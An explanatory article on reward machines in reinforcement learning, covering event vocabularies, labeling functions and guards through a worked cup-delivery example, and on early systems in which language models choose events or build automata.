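# How language models choose events and write labeling functions for reward machines

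## Reward machines, event vocabularies and labeling functions

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that specifies when a reinforcement learning agent receives reward. Its inputs are events, such as the agent picking up a key, and it gives reward when those events occur in the right order. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and other researchers have since applied it to planning, robotics and teams of agents. Before a reward machine can give any reward, someone has to choose which events it can use and build something that detects them. Human experts did both at first, but since 2022 researchers have passed more and more of this work to language models.

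### Rewards that depend on history

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect as much reward as possible, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight than earlier ones. In the standard mathematical model of this process, the Markov decision process, reward depends only on the current state, the action and the resulting state, not on what happened earlier.

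Many ordinary tasks break that assumption. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) gives an example in OfficeWorld, a 12 by 9 grid in which the agent observes only its own position. The agent should earn a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. An agent that starts at square (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back and walks two squares down to the office earns the reward. An agent that walks straight down from the same starting square reaches the office by the same last move, but should earn nothing. No function of position and action can reward the first agent but not the second. Such rewards are called non-Markovian.

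One remedy is to add the missing fact to the environment by hand, for instance with a variable that records whether the agent has coffee. Alechina and Logan point out in *Lecture 2*, their teaching slides on reward machines, that this means modifying the environment's states for each task. A reward machine stores this memory separately, so a designer can change the task without modifying the environment.

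### The parts of a reward machine

Formally, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, P, δ, R, u0, F⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states. The current one serves as the memory of what has happened so far.
- P is a finite set of propositions, yes-or-no statements about the environment such as "the agent holds the key". It is the machine's event vocabulary, and the machine can depend on nothing outside it.
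- δ is the transition function. It takes a machine state and the set of propositions true at this step, and returns the next machine state.
- R is the reward function. It takes the same two inputs and returns a number.
- u0 is the initial machine state.
- F is the set of terminal states, which end the task.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) calls this version, which is enough here, a simple reward machine. In the paper's general version, the machine outputs a reward function at each step instead of a number, which lets a designer give a robot a small penalty for every large force it applies to its joints.

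A label is the set of propositions that are true at one step. A labeling function L: S → 2^P maps each environment state in S to its label, where 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. One can think of L as a set of detectors, one for each proposition. A detector may be a few lines of code, a trained classifier or a prompted model.

Without the labeling function L, the propositions are symbols with no meaning. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a boss who tells an employee to get the "dax" and throw away the "blick". The employee knows the order of the steps but can't carry them out without knowing what the words refer to. The same automaton can therefore define different tasks when it is paired with different labeling functions.

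At every step the environment moves to a new state, L turns that state into a label, δ turns the label and the current machine state into the next machine state, and R gives the reward. The agent chooses its actions based on both the environment state and the machine state. The reward is Markovian again over these pairs, so ordinary learning algorithms apply.

The explicit structure can also speed up learning. After each real step, an algorithm can work out what the reward and next machine state would have been from every other machine state, and learn from those results too. For example, an agent that enters the office before it has coffee also learns how to reach the office once it has some. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points. With the extra experience, the robot averaged 9 laps by the end of training,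 while the same base algorithm without it was still no better than random after 30 million steps. The extra experience relies on the labeling function, so a wrong label causes errors in what the agent learns for several machine states at once.

### A key, a door and a goal

Consider an agent that must get a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The vocabulary has three propositions:

- *key*: the agent holds the key
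- *door*: the door is open
- *goal*: the agent stands on the goal square

The machine has three states and one terminal state. In u0 the agent still needs the key, in u1 it needs to open the door, and in u2 it needs to reach the goal. When *key* is true in u0, the machine moves to u1 and gives a reward of 0.1. When *door* is true in u1, it moves to u2 and gives another 0.1. When *goal* is true in u2, it moves to the terminal state and gives a reward of 1. Otherwise it stays in its current state and gives no reward.

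A short episode of six steps runs as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Machine state before → after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks toward the key | { } | u0 → u0 | 0 |
| 2 | picks up the key | {key} | u0 → u1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | walks to the door | {key} | u1 → u1 | 0 |
| 4 | opens the door | {key, door} | u1 → u2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | walks through | {key, door} | u2 → u2 | 0 |
| 6 | steps onto the goal | {key, door, goal} | u2 → terminal | 1 |

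The third column, read from top to bottom, is the episode's label trace. The total reward is 1.2. Anyone with the six labels and the machine can recompute the reward at every step without knowing where the walls were or which way the agent turned.

Steps 2 and 3 have the same label but different rewards. The label {key} gives a reward of 0.1 in state u0 and 0 in state u1, so the machine rewards the agent once for getting the key and not for every step spent carrying it.

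Labels are meant to discard detail, but Parac and colleagues state that they must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the task. If two episodes should receive different rewards but produce the same label trace, no automaton over that vocabulary can distinguish them. Even with a better vocabulary, a reward machine can express only patterns that a regular expression can describe, because it has finitely many states. It therefore cannot keep an unbounded count of how often something has happened.

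### Guards and the number of labels

Each proposition is either in a label or not, so n propositions allow up to 2^n labels. Three propositions allow 8, and ten allow 1,024. A table of δ with one row for each label and machine state quickly becomes impractical, so designers write guards instead. A guard is a logical formula over the propositions, attached to a transition. The machine takes the transition when the label makes the formula true, counting propositions in the label as true and all others as false. The guard *key* on the transition out of u0 covers four of the eight possible labels.

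In most environments, far fewer than 2^n labels ever occur. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a gridworld with five propositions, for standing on something red, green, blue, circular or triangular. Five propositions allow 32 labels, but only seven can occur, because every object has exactly one color and one shape and the agent stands on at most one object. The seven are the empty label and one label for each of the six objects.

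A label can also contain many more propositions than are needed to satisfy a guard. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MiniGrid, a family of small gridworlds with keys, balls and doors. The agent faces a blue ball and can see a purple square beside a green key. The label for this view contains six propositions, including "in front of a ball", "in front of a blue ball" and several descriptions of the square and the key at different levels of detail. The machine's first guard requires only "in front of a ball", so the other five propositions don't affect whether it is satisfied.

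Guards on transitions out of the same machine state must not both be true, or the next state would be ambiguous. The usual fix is to add a negation, and its placement can change the task. In one OfficeWorld task, the agent has to deliver coffee without stepping on the decorations. The 2018 version of the machine rewards delivery whenever *office* is true, whatever else is true at that step. The 2020 version also requires *decoration* to be false. An agent that reached the office and broke a decoration in a single step would get a reward of 1 from the older machine and 0 from the newer one. The two machines behave the same on the published map because no square is both an office and a decoration.

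### Lasting and momentary propositions

All three propositions in the key-and-door example are lasting, meaning that they stay true until something changes them. For example, *key* remains in every label from step 2 onward because the agent never drops the key. A momentary proposition is true only at the step when its event happens. Parac and Ardon use both kinds. In their robot-arm environment, "the drawer is open" is lasting, while in their object-collecting environment, "a red object was just picked up" is momentary.

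The example could use only momentary propositions: "just picked up the key", "just opened the door" and "just reached the goal". The label trace would then contain one proposition at each of steps 2, 4 and 6 and none at the other steps. The machine would pass through the same states and give the same reward of 1.2.

Lasting and momentary propositions lead to different rewards if the door is already open when the episode starts. With lasting propositions, the label at step 2 is {key, door}, and the machine moves to u1. At step 3 *door* is still true, so the machine moves to u2 and gives a reward of 0.1, even though the agent never touched the door. With momentary propositions, the machine stays in u1 because no opening occurs. The agent could walk through the door and stand on the goal, but it would get no further reward unless it went back, closed the door and opened it again. The lasting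 version is closer to what the designer wants if the door matters only as a way through, but the momentary version is closer if the point is to teach the agent to open doors.

The choice between momentary events and lasting propositions also matters when a task repeats an event. One of Parac and Ardon's tasks is to pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball. With momentary pickup events, the guard on the last transition becomes true only when the agent picks up a second ball. If the vocabulary instead uses a lasting proposition such as "the agent has picked up a ball", that guard is true as soon as the agent picks up the box, and the machine gives the reward before the agent has picked up the second ball.

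Labeling functions also need more information to detect momentary propositions. A single environment state may show that the agent holds the key, but not that it just picked the key up. Toro Icarte and colleagues defined L over single states in 2018. In their later paper, they defined it over the old state, the action and the new state, which lets a detector compare the states before and after the action.

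### Who supplies the parts

In the original 2018 work, experts supplied the propositions, the labeling function and the finished reward machines as inputs to the learning algorithm. The OfficeWorld vocabulary had eight propositions, one for each kind of marked location, and the labeling function detected them by looking up the agent's square on the map. Toro Icarte and colleagues remarked that once the relevant events exist, writing a new machine over them is straightforward. Much of the effort in a new environment therefore goes into the vocabulary and its detectors.

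According to the 2020 paper, existing methods for learning the automaton from experience all assumed a correct labeling function, and how to learn both together "remains unknown". The paper also called its own assumption of perfect event detectors unrealistic for many real-world problems. Five years later, Li and colleagues found that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages still relied on hand-designed detectors that draw on the simulator. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) likewise describes a ready-made vocabulary and labeling function as a common starting assumption. That assumption is hard to meet outside a simulator. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that must judge from obstructed cameras whether a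 pedestrian is crossing, so its labels may be wrong.

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARM-FM* that "manual, expert-driven design" has confined reward machines to task-specific uses, and they use a language model to do the design instead. The design involves three separate jobs: naming the propositions, connecting them into an automaton (with its states, guards and rewards), and building the detectors. Published systems divide these jobs in different ways, and some use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, for detection.

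| System | Naming the propositions | Wiring the automaton | Detecting the events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning for reward machines, Toro Icarte and colleagues | expert | expert | expert's labeling function |
| Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues | expert | learned from label traces | sensors that may err |
| Ground-Compose-Reinforce, Li and colleagues | expert | whoever sets the task | classifier trained on labeled episodes |
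| ARM-FM, Creus Castanyer and colleagues | language model | language model | code that the model writes |
| RM-VLM, Parac and Ardon | language model | language model | vision-language model |

Wiring is the job closest to translation, and current models do it well. Parac and Ardon gave the open model Gemma-4-31B a fixed list of propositions and asked it to build each machine from separate sub-tasks. In all 120 runs, the model's machine was equivalent to the expert's. This could be checked because the expert's machine used the same propositions.

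What follows covers how to name the propositions and build their detectors. A correct automaton can still reward the wrong behavior if its vocabulary omits a relevant fact, or if the detector for "the door is open" fires when the agent is only standing beside the door.

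## One delivery task under four event vocabularies

A robot must bring a clean cup to a desk, but a dirty cup is closer. This constructed example is small enough to work out every reward by hand, and it shows how the choice of propositions determines what the robot learns.

The robot moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The desk is in cell 0, the robot starts in cell 1, the dirty cup is in cell 3, and the clean cup is in cell 5. At each step the robot can move one cell, pick up a cup in its own cell, put down the cup it holds, or wait. It can hold one cup at a time. The task is complete when the robot is at the desk holding the clean cup.

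Delivering the dirty cup takes 6 steps: two moves, the pickup and three moves back. Delivering the clean cup takes 10: four moves, the pickup and five moves back. The discount factor is 0.95, so a reward of 1 at step k is worth 0.95^k at the start. Parac and colleagues do not discount the first step. Their convention would divide every value below by 0.95, which would not change any of the comparisons.

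### Equal label traces earn equal rewards

Suppose two histories have the same label trace L1, L2, …, Ln. The machine starts in u0 in both. If it is in the same state u in both after t − 1 steps, then at step t it reads the same label Lt, gives the same reward R(u, Lt), and moves to the same next state δ(u, Lt). By induction, the rewards are equal at every step, so their sums are equal under any discount factor.

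This proof holds for any number of machine states and any reward sizes, so adding states or changing the rewards cannot separate the two histories. The designer has to change the vocabulary or the labeling function.

The proof covers simple reward machines, the kind used so far. In the general version of Toro Icarte and colleagues, two histories with the same label trace still lead to the same machine state, but the rewards can differ because the reward function that the machine outputs can check the environment state for a clean cup. Someone would still have to write that check, but in the reward function instead of the labeling function.

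Because of this limit, Parac and colleagues require labels to preserve enough of the history. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which presents a method for learning automata from label traces, makes an earlier form of the same assumption, that the labels seen during an episode determine whether the episode has ended and whether the agent reached the goal. A designer can test a set of labels by looking for two histories that deserve different rewards and checking whether their label traces differ.

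A related result concerns behavior instead of reward. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) show that if an agent should act differently in the same environment state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states, so their label traces must differ too. For example, suppose the robot observes only its own position and is standing in cell 2. It should go left to the desk if it holds the clean cup and turn back if it holds the dirty cup, so some label along the way must differ between the two cases. Shehab and colleagues collect such pairs of histories from an agent's known policy and give them to a solver as constraints. The solver then finds a labeling function and an automaton together, without being given labels or rewards.

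### Vocabulary 1: too coarse

The first vocabulary has two propositions:

- *picked_up_cup*: the robot has just picked up a cup (momentary)
- *at_desk*: the robot is in cell 0 (lasting)

The machine moves from u0 to u1 when *picked_up_cup* is true. It moves from u1 to the terminal state when *at_desk* is true, and gives a reward of 1. This looks like a reasonable reading of "bring a cup to the desk".

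The 6-step dirty delivery is worth 0.95^6, or about 0.74. The 10-step clean delivery is worth 0.95^10, or about 0.60. A learning algorithm that works perfectly will therefore train the robot to deliver the dirty cup.

Changing the discount factor or the size of the reward doesn't make the robot prefer the clean cup. With no discounting, both deliveries are worth 1 and the robot has no reason to prefer either. A larger reward raises both values in the same proportion. A designer who knows the map might add machine states that count steps and give no reward for any delivery before step 10. The robot could then wait for two steps, pick up the dirty cup at step 5, wait for two more on the way back and arrive at step 10. Its label trace would be four empty labels, {picked_up_cup}, four empty labels and {at_desk}, which is also the trace of the clean delivery. By the proof above, every simple reward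 machine over Vocabulary 1 must give the two deliveries the same reward.

A vocabulary is too coarse for a task when two histories that should earn different rewards have the same label trace. This fault may not show during training. If someone swaps the cups so that the clean one is in cell 3, the same machine trains the robot to deliver a clean cup in 6 steps, and an observer would see nothing wrong. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar problem for automata learned from data. On one OfficeWorld map, the agent cannot reach the office without first crossing the coffee machine, so the automaton learned from that map leaves the coffee out. There the vocabulary is adequate and the automaton is at fault, but in both cases the mistake stays hidden because the map never presents the two histories that would expose it. Training on several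 maps partly remedies the problem for the learned automaton, but for Vocabulary 1 it would only reveal the problem.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent. One of its definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies. Under the looser of its two tests, a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is worth more, from the start, than every unacceptable one. Vocabulary 1 fails this test because an acceptable policy is worth 0.60 and an unacceptable one 0.74. The paper proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that reads only the current step, but the cup task is not one of them. If the environment state records which cup the robot holds, an ordinary reward function can express the task by giving 1 for standing at the desk with the clean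 cup, whereas no simple reward machine over Vocabulary 1 can express it.

This is consistent with published results on how much reward machines can express, because those results concern machines that read the full transition (old state, action and new state), which amounts to the finest possible vocabulary. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define reward machines without a labeling function. They compare 17 ways of specifying objectives and prove that reward machines can express tasks that linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, cannot, and vice versa. A machine that reads only a chosen vocabulary of events can express much less than these results suggest.

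Vocabulary 1 has a second fault. Suppose the cup slips from the gripper at step 4, just after the pickup. No proposition changes, the machine stays in u1, and the robot arrives at the desk empty-handed at step 6 for the full 0.74. This is a missing event: something happens that should change the reward, and no proposition registers it. A missing event makes a vocabulary too coarse, but a designer can easily overlook it, because the instruction "bring a clean cup to the desk" mentions cleanliness and doesn't mention dropping anything. (A language model left out the corresponding event, dropping the key, in a key-and-door machine discussed under ARM-FM.)

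Leaving out the event gives the robot little reason to put the cup down on purpose, since that takes an extra step and lowers the value to 0.95^7, or about 0.70. The omission matters more when the robot loses the cup by accident, because it then has no reason to go back for it. If carrying a cup were slow or risky, the robot would also have a reason to get rid of it.

### Vocabulary 2: cleanliness and holding

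The second vocabulary has three propositions, all lasting:

- *holding*: the robot has a cup in its gripper
- *clean*: the cup that the robot last picked up is clean
- *at_desk*: the robot is in cell 0

*Holding* replaces *picked_up_cup*, because a pickup is the step at which *holding* becomes true. The new machine has two states before the terminal one, u0 when the robot is not carrying a clean cup and u1 when it is.

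| From | Guard | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | *holding* and *clean* | u1 | 0 |
| u1 | not (*holding* and *clean*) | u0 | 0 |
| u1 | *holding* and *clean* and *at_desk* | terminal | 1 |

When no guard is true, the machine stays in its current state. On the dirty delivery, *clean* is false throughout, so the machine never leaves u0 and the episode earns no reward. On the clean delivery, the machine moves to u1 at step 5 and gives its reward at step 10, for a value of 0.60. If the clean cup slips at step 6, *holding* becomes false, the machine returns to u0, and the robot has to fetch the cup again before it can earn the reward. This vocabulary passes the test that Vocabulary 1 failed, because every policy that delivers the clean cup, however slowly, is worth more than 0 and every other policy is worth 0.

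In the first machine, u1 meant that the robot had picked up a cup at some point, and no later label could change that. In the second, u1 reflects the latest label. The second machine hardly needs its memory, since a machine with one state and the single guard "*holding* and *clean* and *at_desk*" would give the same rewards in all these episodes. The extra state is still useful because the agent and the learning algorithm can use it to recognize that part of the task is done.

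The arrow from u1 back to u0 matters as much as the new proposition. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* includes a task, CoffeeDrop, in which an OfficeWorld agent drops its coffee whenever it steps on a decoration and must then go back for more. The vocabulary has no proposition for holding coffee, but it does have one for stepping on a decoration, so the labels contain enough information. The learning method found an automaton in 0.6 seconds on average when loops were allowed, but only 10 of 20 runs found one when loops were forbidden. In a harder version with both coffee and mail, only 2 of 20 runs without loops succeeded. An automaton without loops needs a new set of states for each time the agent might drop the coffee.

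Loops create another risk if the designer adds intermediate rewards, because the robot can collect the same reward repeatedly. Suppose the machine also gave 0.1 for each move from u0 to u1, as the key-and-door machine did for its early steps. A robot that delivers the clean cup directly would earn a discounted 0.1 × 0.95^5 + 0.95^10, or about 0.68. A robot that stays in cell 5, putting the cup down and picking it up again every two steps, would earn 0.1 × 0.95^5 / (1 − 0.95^2), or about 0.79. The robot would therefore earn more by never delivering the cup, even though the vocabulary and detectors are correct.

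Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem. The designer assigns each machine state a number Φ, its potential, and each move from u to u′ adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Moving back from u1 to u0 then cancels the reward added by moving forward, apart from the discount. The method provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Toro Icarte et al. and Parac et al. both use it to provide intermediate rewards.

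### Vocabulary 3: too fine

The third vocabulary tries to include every distinction, because leaving one out can be dangerous. It has one proposition for each pairing of five things (the robot, the clean cup, the dirty cup, the desk and a wastebasket) with six cells, such as "the clean cup is in cell 4". That makes 30 propositions and 2^30 possible labels, so Vocabulary 2 has 8 labels and this one has more than a billion. Most of the billion can never occur, since nothing is in two cells at once. The desk and the wastebasket don't move, and the other three things can each be in any of six cells, which leaves 216 labels.

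A labeling function is a form of state abstraction, which Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe as treating groups of states as indistinguishable by ignoring irrelevant information. Vocabulary 1 ignores something relevant, because it groups together all states in which the robot is at the desk, whatever it holds. Vocabulary 3 ignores almost nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that an abstraction that merges only identical situations gives no savings where no two situations are alike. However, state abstraction usually simplifies the agent's input, whereas a labeling function simplifies only the reward machine's input. A robot trained with Vocabulary 1 may still see that its cup is dirty, even though its reward doesn't depend on that.

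A vocabulary is too fine when it makes distinctions that do not affect the intended reward. It can still express the task, but the excess detail causes other problems. On this map, the guard "the robot is in cell 0 and the clean cup is in cell 0" is enough, because a cup gets to the desk only if the robot carries it there. The finest vocabulary, with as many propositions as there are states, is always large enough in the setting of Shehab and colleagues, where each state has exactly one proposition.

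One drawback is that the guards depend on the map. If someone moves the desk to cell 2, the guard above rewards the robot for bringing the cup to an empty cell. A guard that works wherever the desk stands must list six alternatives: desk, robot and clean cup all in cell 0, or all in cell 1, and so on. Vocabulary 2 needs only *at_desk*, because the detector accounts for the desk's location.

Lists of alternatives and surplus propositions both slow down a program that learns the automaton from label traces. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* reports the average learning time for two OfficeWorld tasks, with a limit of two hours for each automaton. In CoffeeMail, the agent must deliver coffee and mail to the office, and in VisitABCD, it must visit four marked places in order.

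| Task | Relevant propositions only | All eight propositions | All eight, with up to two alternatives per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoffeeMail | 1.5 s | 18.9 s | 2,252.7 s (15 of 20 runs finished) |
| VisitABCD | 9.2 s | 163.2 s | 1 of 20 runs finished |

The irrelevant propositions slowed the search by a factor of 13 to 18, partly because the learner needed more example traces to rule them out. For VisitABCD, it needed 55 traces instead of 31. The irrelevant propositions made almost no difference to the agent's final performance.

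Even those times required compressing the traces by deleting empty or repeated labels. Without compression, CoffeeMail took 9,314.6 seconds instead of 18.9, and no VisitABCD run finished. Compression would barely help with Vocabulary 3, because its labels are never empty and change whenever the robot moves. Other learning methods also scale poorly. *FORM* (2025) reports that learning quickly becomes infeasible as the number of propositions, alternatives or machine states grows. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), whose method estimates both the labels and the automaton, predicts that larger vocabularies will slow both estimates. A language model that writes the automaton directly avoids this search, but it still has to pick the right propositions from a longer list.

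False labels are a problem no matter who writes the machine. Suppose each detector independently has a 0.001 probability of wrongly reporting its proposition as true at each step, and an episode lasts 50 steps. With n propositions, there are 50n chances of an error, so the probability of at least one false label in an episode is 1 − 0.999^(50n).

- For 3 propositions it is 1 − 0.999^150, about 14%.
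- For 30 propositions it is 1 − 0.999^1500, about 78%.

These figures are for the case where every proposition is false at every step. In Vocabulary 3, five propositions are always true and can't be falsely reported, which lowers the 78% to about 71%. To bring the figure for 30 propositions back down to 14%, each detector would need to make a tenth as many errors.

Dividing propositions more finely also tends to make their detectors less reliable when they fire, because each proposition is true less often. Parac and colleagues give an example from OfficeWorld, where 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine. A sensor that is right 99% of the time, both when coffee is present and when it is absent, is correct only about 65% of the times it reports coffee. For the office, which occupies one square, the same calculation gives about 48%.

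Most false labels don't affect the reward, however, because a label affects the machine only through the guards on transitions out of its current state. Over Vocabulary 3, the guard for delivery mentions two propositions, so errors in the other 28 never change the reward. While the robot is away from the desk, a false delivery requires both relevant detectors to misfire in the same step, which has a probability of one in a million. A false delivery is much more likely when the robot is at the desk without the cup, because a single false report of the clean cup in cell 0 then completes the task.

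A robot could try to exploit such errors by walking to the desk in one step and waiting there for a false label. At an error rate of 0.001 per step, this strategy is worth about 0.02, compared with 0.60 for a real delivery. It becomes the better strategy only when the error rate exceeds about 0.08 per step. If errors are independent, then, moderate accuracy is enough in this example to keep real delivery the better strategy, and only the few detectors that the guards use need to be that accurate.

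The damage also depends on how long an error lasts. In Vocabulary 1, one false *picked_up_cup* moves the machine to u1 permanently, and the robot can then collect the reward by walking to the desk. The chance of such a false label over 50 steps in u0 is about 5%. In Vocabulary 2, a false *clean* while the robot carries the dirty cup also moves the machine to u1, but the next correct label moves it back. This recovery is possible because *clean* is a lasting proposition that is labeled repeatedly, whereas *picked_up_cup* is momentary and reported only once.

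Experiments by Parac and colleagues show how sensor errors accumulate. In the OfficeWorld coffee task, they made the sensors for coffee, office and decorations all unreliable. Their handcrafted machine had a direct route from start to finish for maps where coffee and office share a square, so at every step there was some chance that two simultaneous errors would complete the task. Those chances added up over an episode and could end the task too early. A machine learned from the noisy traces did better. In another test, with sensors at 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in sequence, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. A learner needs some traces without errors, and those become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

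### Vocabulary 4: a proposition the camera cannot detect

The fourth vocabulary has the same three propositions and the same machine as Vocabulary 2. The only change is that the detectors now work from a camera image, which doesn't show the dirt inside the cup. An event is unobservable if the vocabulary includes it but its detector receives the same input whether or not it has happened.

Suppose the detector for *clean* always outputs "clean". Then *clean* is in every label, so we can replace it with "true" in every guard. The guard for delivery, "*holding* and *clean* and *at_desk*", becomes "*holding* and *at_desk*". The same substitution works for any machine over Vocabulary 2, so each one behaves exactly like some machine over {holding, at_desk}, a vocabulary too coarse to distinguish the cups.

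| Episode | Vocabulary 1 | Vocabulary 2 | Vocabulary 4, detector always answers "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty cup delivered at step 6 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Clean cup delivered at step 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Dirty cup dropped, robot arrives at step 6 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean cup dropped, robot arrives at step 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The robot again learns to deliver the dirty cup, although the machine still detects an empty gripper. This failure is harder to find than the one in Vocabulary 1 because the list of propositions and the automaton appear to require a clean cup. Only testing the detector on a dirty cup exposes the error.

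A detector that always returns "not clean" would withhold the reward from every delivery. The robot would learn nothing, but the designer would soon notice. A detector that guesses at random wouldn't help either, because it would label both cups clean equally often and the dirty one would still arrive four steps sooner.

Even with better cameras, the detector may be right only some of the time. Suppose it always recognizes a clean cup but mistakes the dirty one for clean with probability p, and its output at the pickup stands for the rest of the episode. Because the robot can see the machine state, it can pick up the dirty cup on its way and check whether the machine moves to u1. If it does, the robot delivers the dirty cup for 0.74. If not, the robot puts it down, goes on to the clean cup and delivers that at step 12, for about 0.54. Going straight to the clean cup earns 0.60, so trying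 the dirty one first is better once p exceeds about 30%. If the robot had to commit to one cup in advance, p would have to exceed about 81% for the dirty cup to be the better choice. With a detector that catches two dirty cups out of three, the robot would therefore still learn to try the dirty one first.

In a simulator the problem can disappear, because code can read from the simulator state whether a cup is clean, even if no camera could detect it. The framework of Abel, Dabney and colleagues allows for this gap, since a designer may know every detail of the environment while the agent perceives only part of it. The reward would then be correct during training, but the robot sees the machine state as well as its camera image, and it may come to rely on the machine state to tell whether it has picked up the right cup. A real robot with only the camera would not have that information.

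The designer could also replace *clean* with something visible that usually goes with it, such as "the cup came from cell 5". The rewards would then be correct on this map, but because they depend on where the robot found the cup, they would be wrong if someone put a dirty cup in cell 5. Keeping a machine-state belief, a probability distribution over machine states that researchers use when labels are uncertain, doesn't help either. If the camera image is the same for both cups, it gives no reason to change the probabilities, so the designer needs another sensor.

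## Events drawn from a model's written instructions or from a given list

In the cup example, a person chose every proposition. The first systems to involve a language model in that choice appeared between 2022 and 2024. They used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. Some systems extracted events from instructions that the model wrote in ordinary English. Others already had a list of events and used the model only to put them in order. The language model didn't build a detector in any of these systems, so something else had to connect the event names to the environment.

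### From numbered steps to an automaton

Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) presented GLM2FSA, a method that produces a controller, in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*. Like a reward machine, the controller is an automaton that needs names for events, reads labels and has guards on its transitions, but each transition outputs an action for the agent instead of a reward.

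The method first asks GPT-3 for the steps of a task. For crossing the road at a traffic light, GPT-3 gave four: find the light, wait for it to turn green, look both ways, and cross if no cars are coming. A grammar parser then finds each verb and its nouns and reduces them to their basic forms, so that "cars are coming" becomes *car come*. Each step becomes one state of the automaton, and a final state follows the last step.

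The parser also uses a fixed set of keywords to classify verb phrases. It treats a phrase as an action unless a keyword marks it as a condition, and every condition becomes a proposition. In the table below, A stands for an action and C for a condition.

| Wording of the step | If C is false | If C is true |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | no condition: do A and go to the next state | same |
| "if C, A" | do nothing and stay | do A and go to the next state |
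| "wait for C, then A" or "A after C" | do nothing and stay | do A and go to the next state |
| "A until C" | do A and stay | do nothing and go to the next state |
| "go to step 1" | no condition: do nothing and go to state 1 | same |

The fourth step is "Cross the road if no cars are coming". The parser finds two verb phrases, *cross road* and *car come*, and two keywords, "if" and "no". "If" makes *car come* a condition, which joins the vocabulary, and "no" makes the guard its negation. *Cross road* remains an action. The state for this step therefore gets two transitions. When *car come* is false, the agent crosses and the automaton moves to its final state. When it is true, the agent does nothing and the automaton stays in the same state.

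The rules treat "if" the same as "wait", which is right for crossing a road but not for every instruction. For example, if the cup is already clean at the step "if the cup is dirty, wash it", the automaton stays in that state forever, whereas a person would skip the step. To prevent this, the instructions need a second sentence that says what to do when the cup is clean.

GPT-3 also wrote steps for crossing where there is no traffic light. The two sets of instructions together gave a vocabulary of four propositions: *car come*, *car pass*, *turn green* and *traffic light*. These came from the words GPT-3 happened to use, so a different answer to the same prompt could have produced others. Yang and colleagues reduced this variation for the keywords by raising the probability that GPT-3 would write them instead of synonyms that the rules don't cover, but they had no such control over the verb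 phrases.

### Two phrases for one event

The instructions for a road without a light tell the agent to cross if no cars are coming and otherwise to wait for the cars to pass. GLM2FSA turns these conditions into two propositions, *car come* and *car pass*. A person would see that both concern whether the road is clear, but nothing in the automaton connects them. Yang and colleagues tested the automaton with a model checker, a program that determines whether every possible run of a system meets a formal requirement. They had to specify by hand in the program's input that once the cars have passed, none are coming, and that cars that are coming eventually pass.

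The method merges plain synonyms automatically. It queries the language model about every pair of verb phrases to check whether the two lead to the same effect. The answer was yes for "cross the road" and "walk across the road", so the method keeps one phrase and uses it in place of the other everywhere. The answer was no for waiting until a call connects and waiting until someone answers it. With n phrases there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 phrases take 190 queries. Merging doesn't help with *car come* and *car pass*, because they are not synonyms.

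Researchers can use the same question to match the model's phrases to an outside vocabulary. In one test, GPT-3 wrote instructions for restarting a modem and a router, and the researchers checked them against a description from Spectrum, an internet provider. GPT-3 wrote "Disconnect the router's power source" where the description had "Turn off the router". The language model classified all four pairs of phrases as equivalent. Once the phrases matched, the model checker could find a real fault in GPT-3's instructions, which left out a two-minute wait after plugging in the modem.

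However, merging phrases makes a vocabulary coarser, and the question about effects doesn't include what the task rewards. If a model answered that "pick up a cup" and "pick up a clean cup" have the same effect, the merged phrase would no longer distinguish clean cups from dirty ones, which was the problem with Vocabulary 1.

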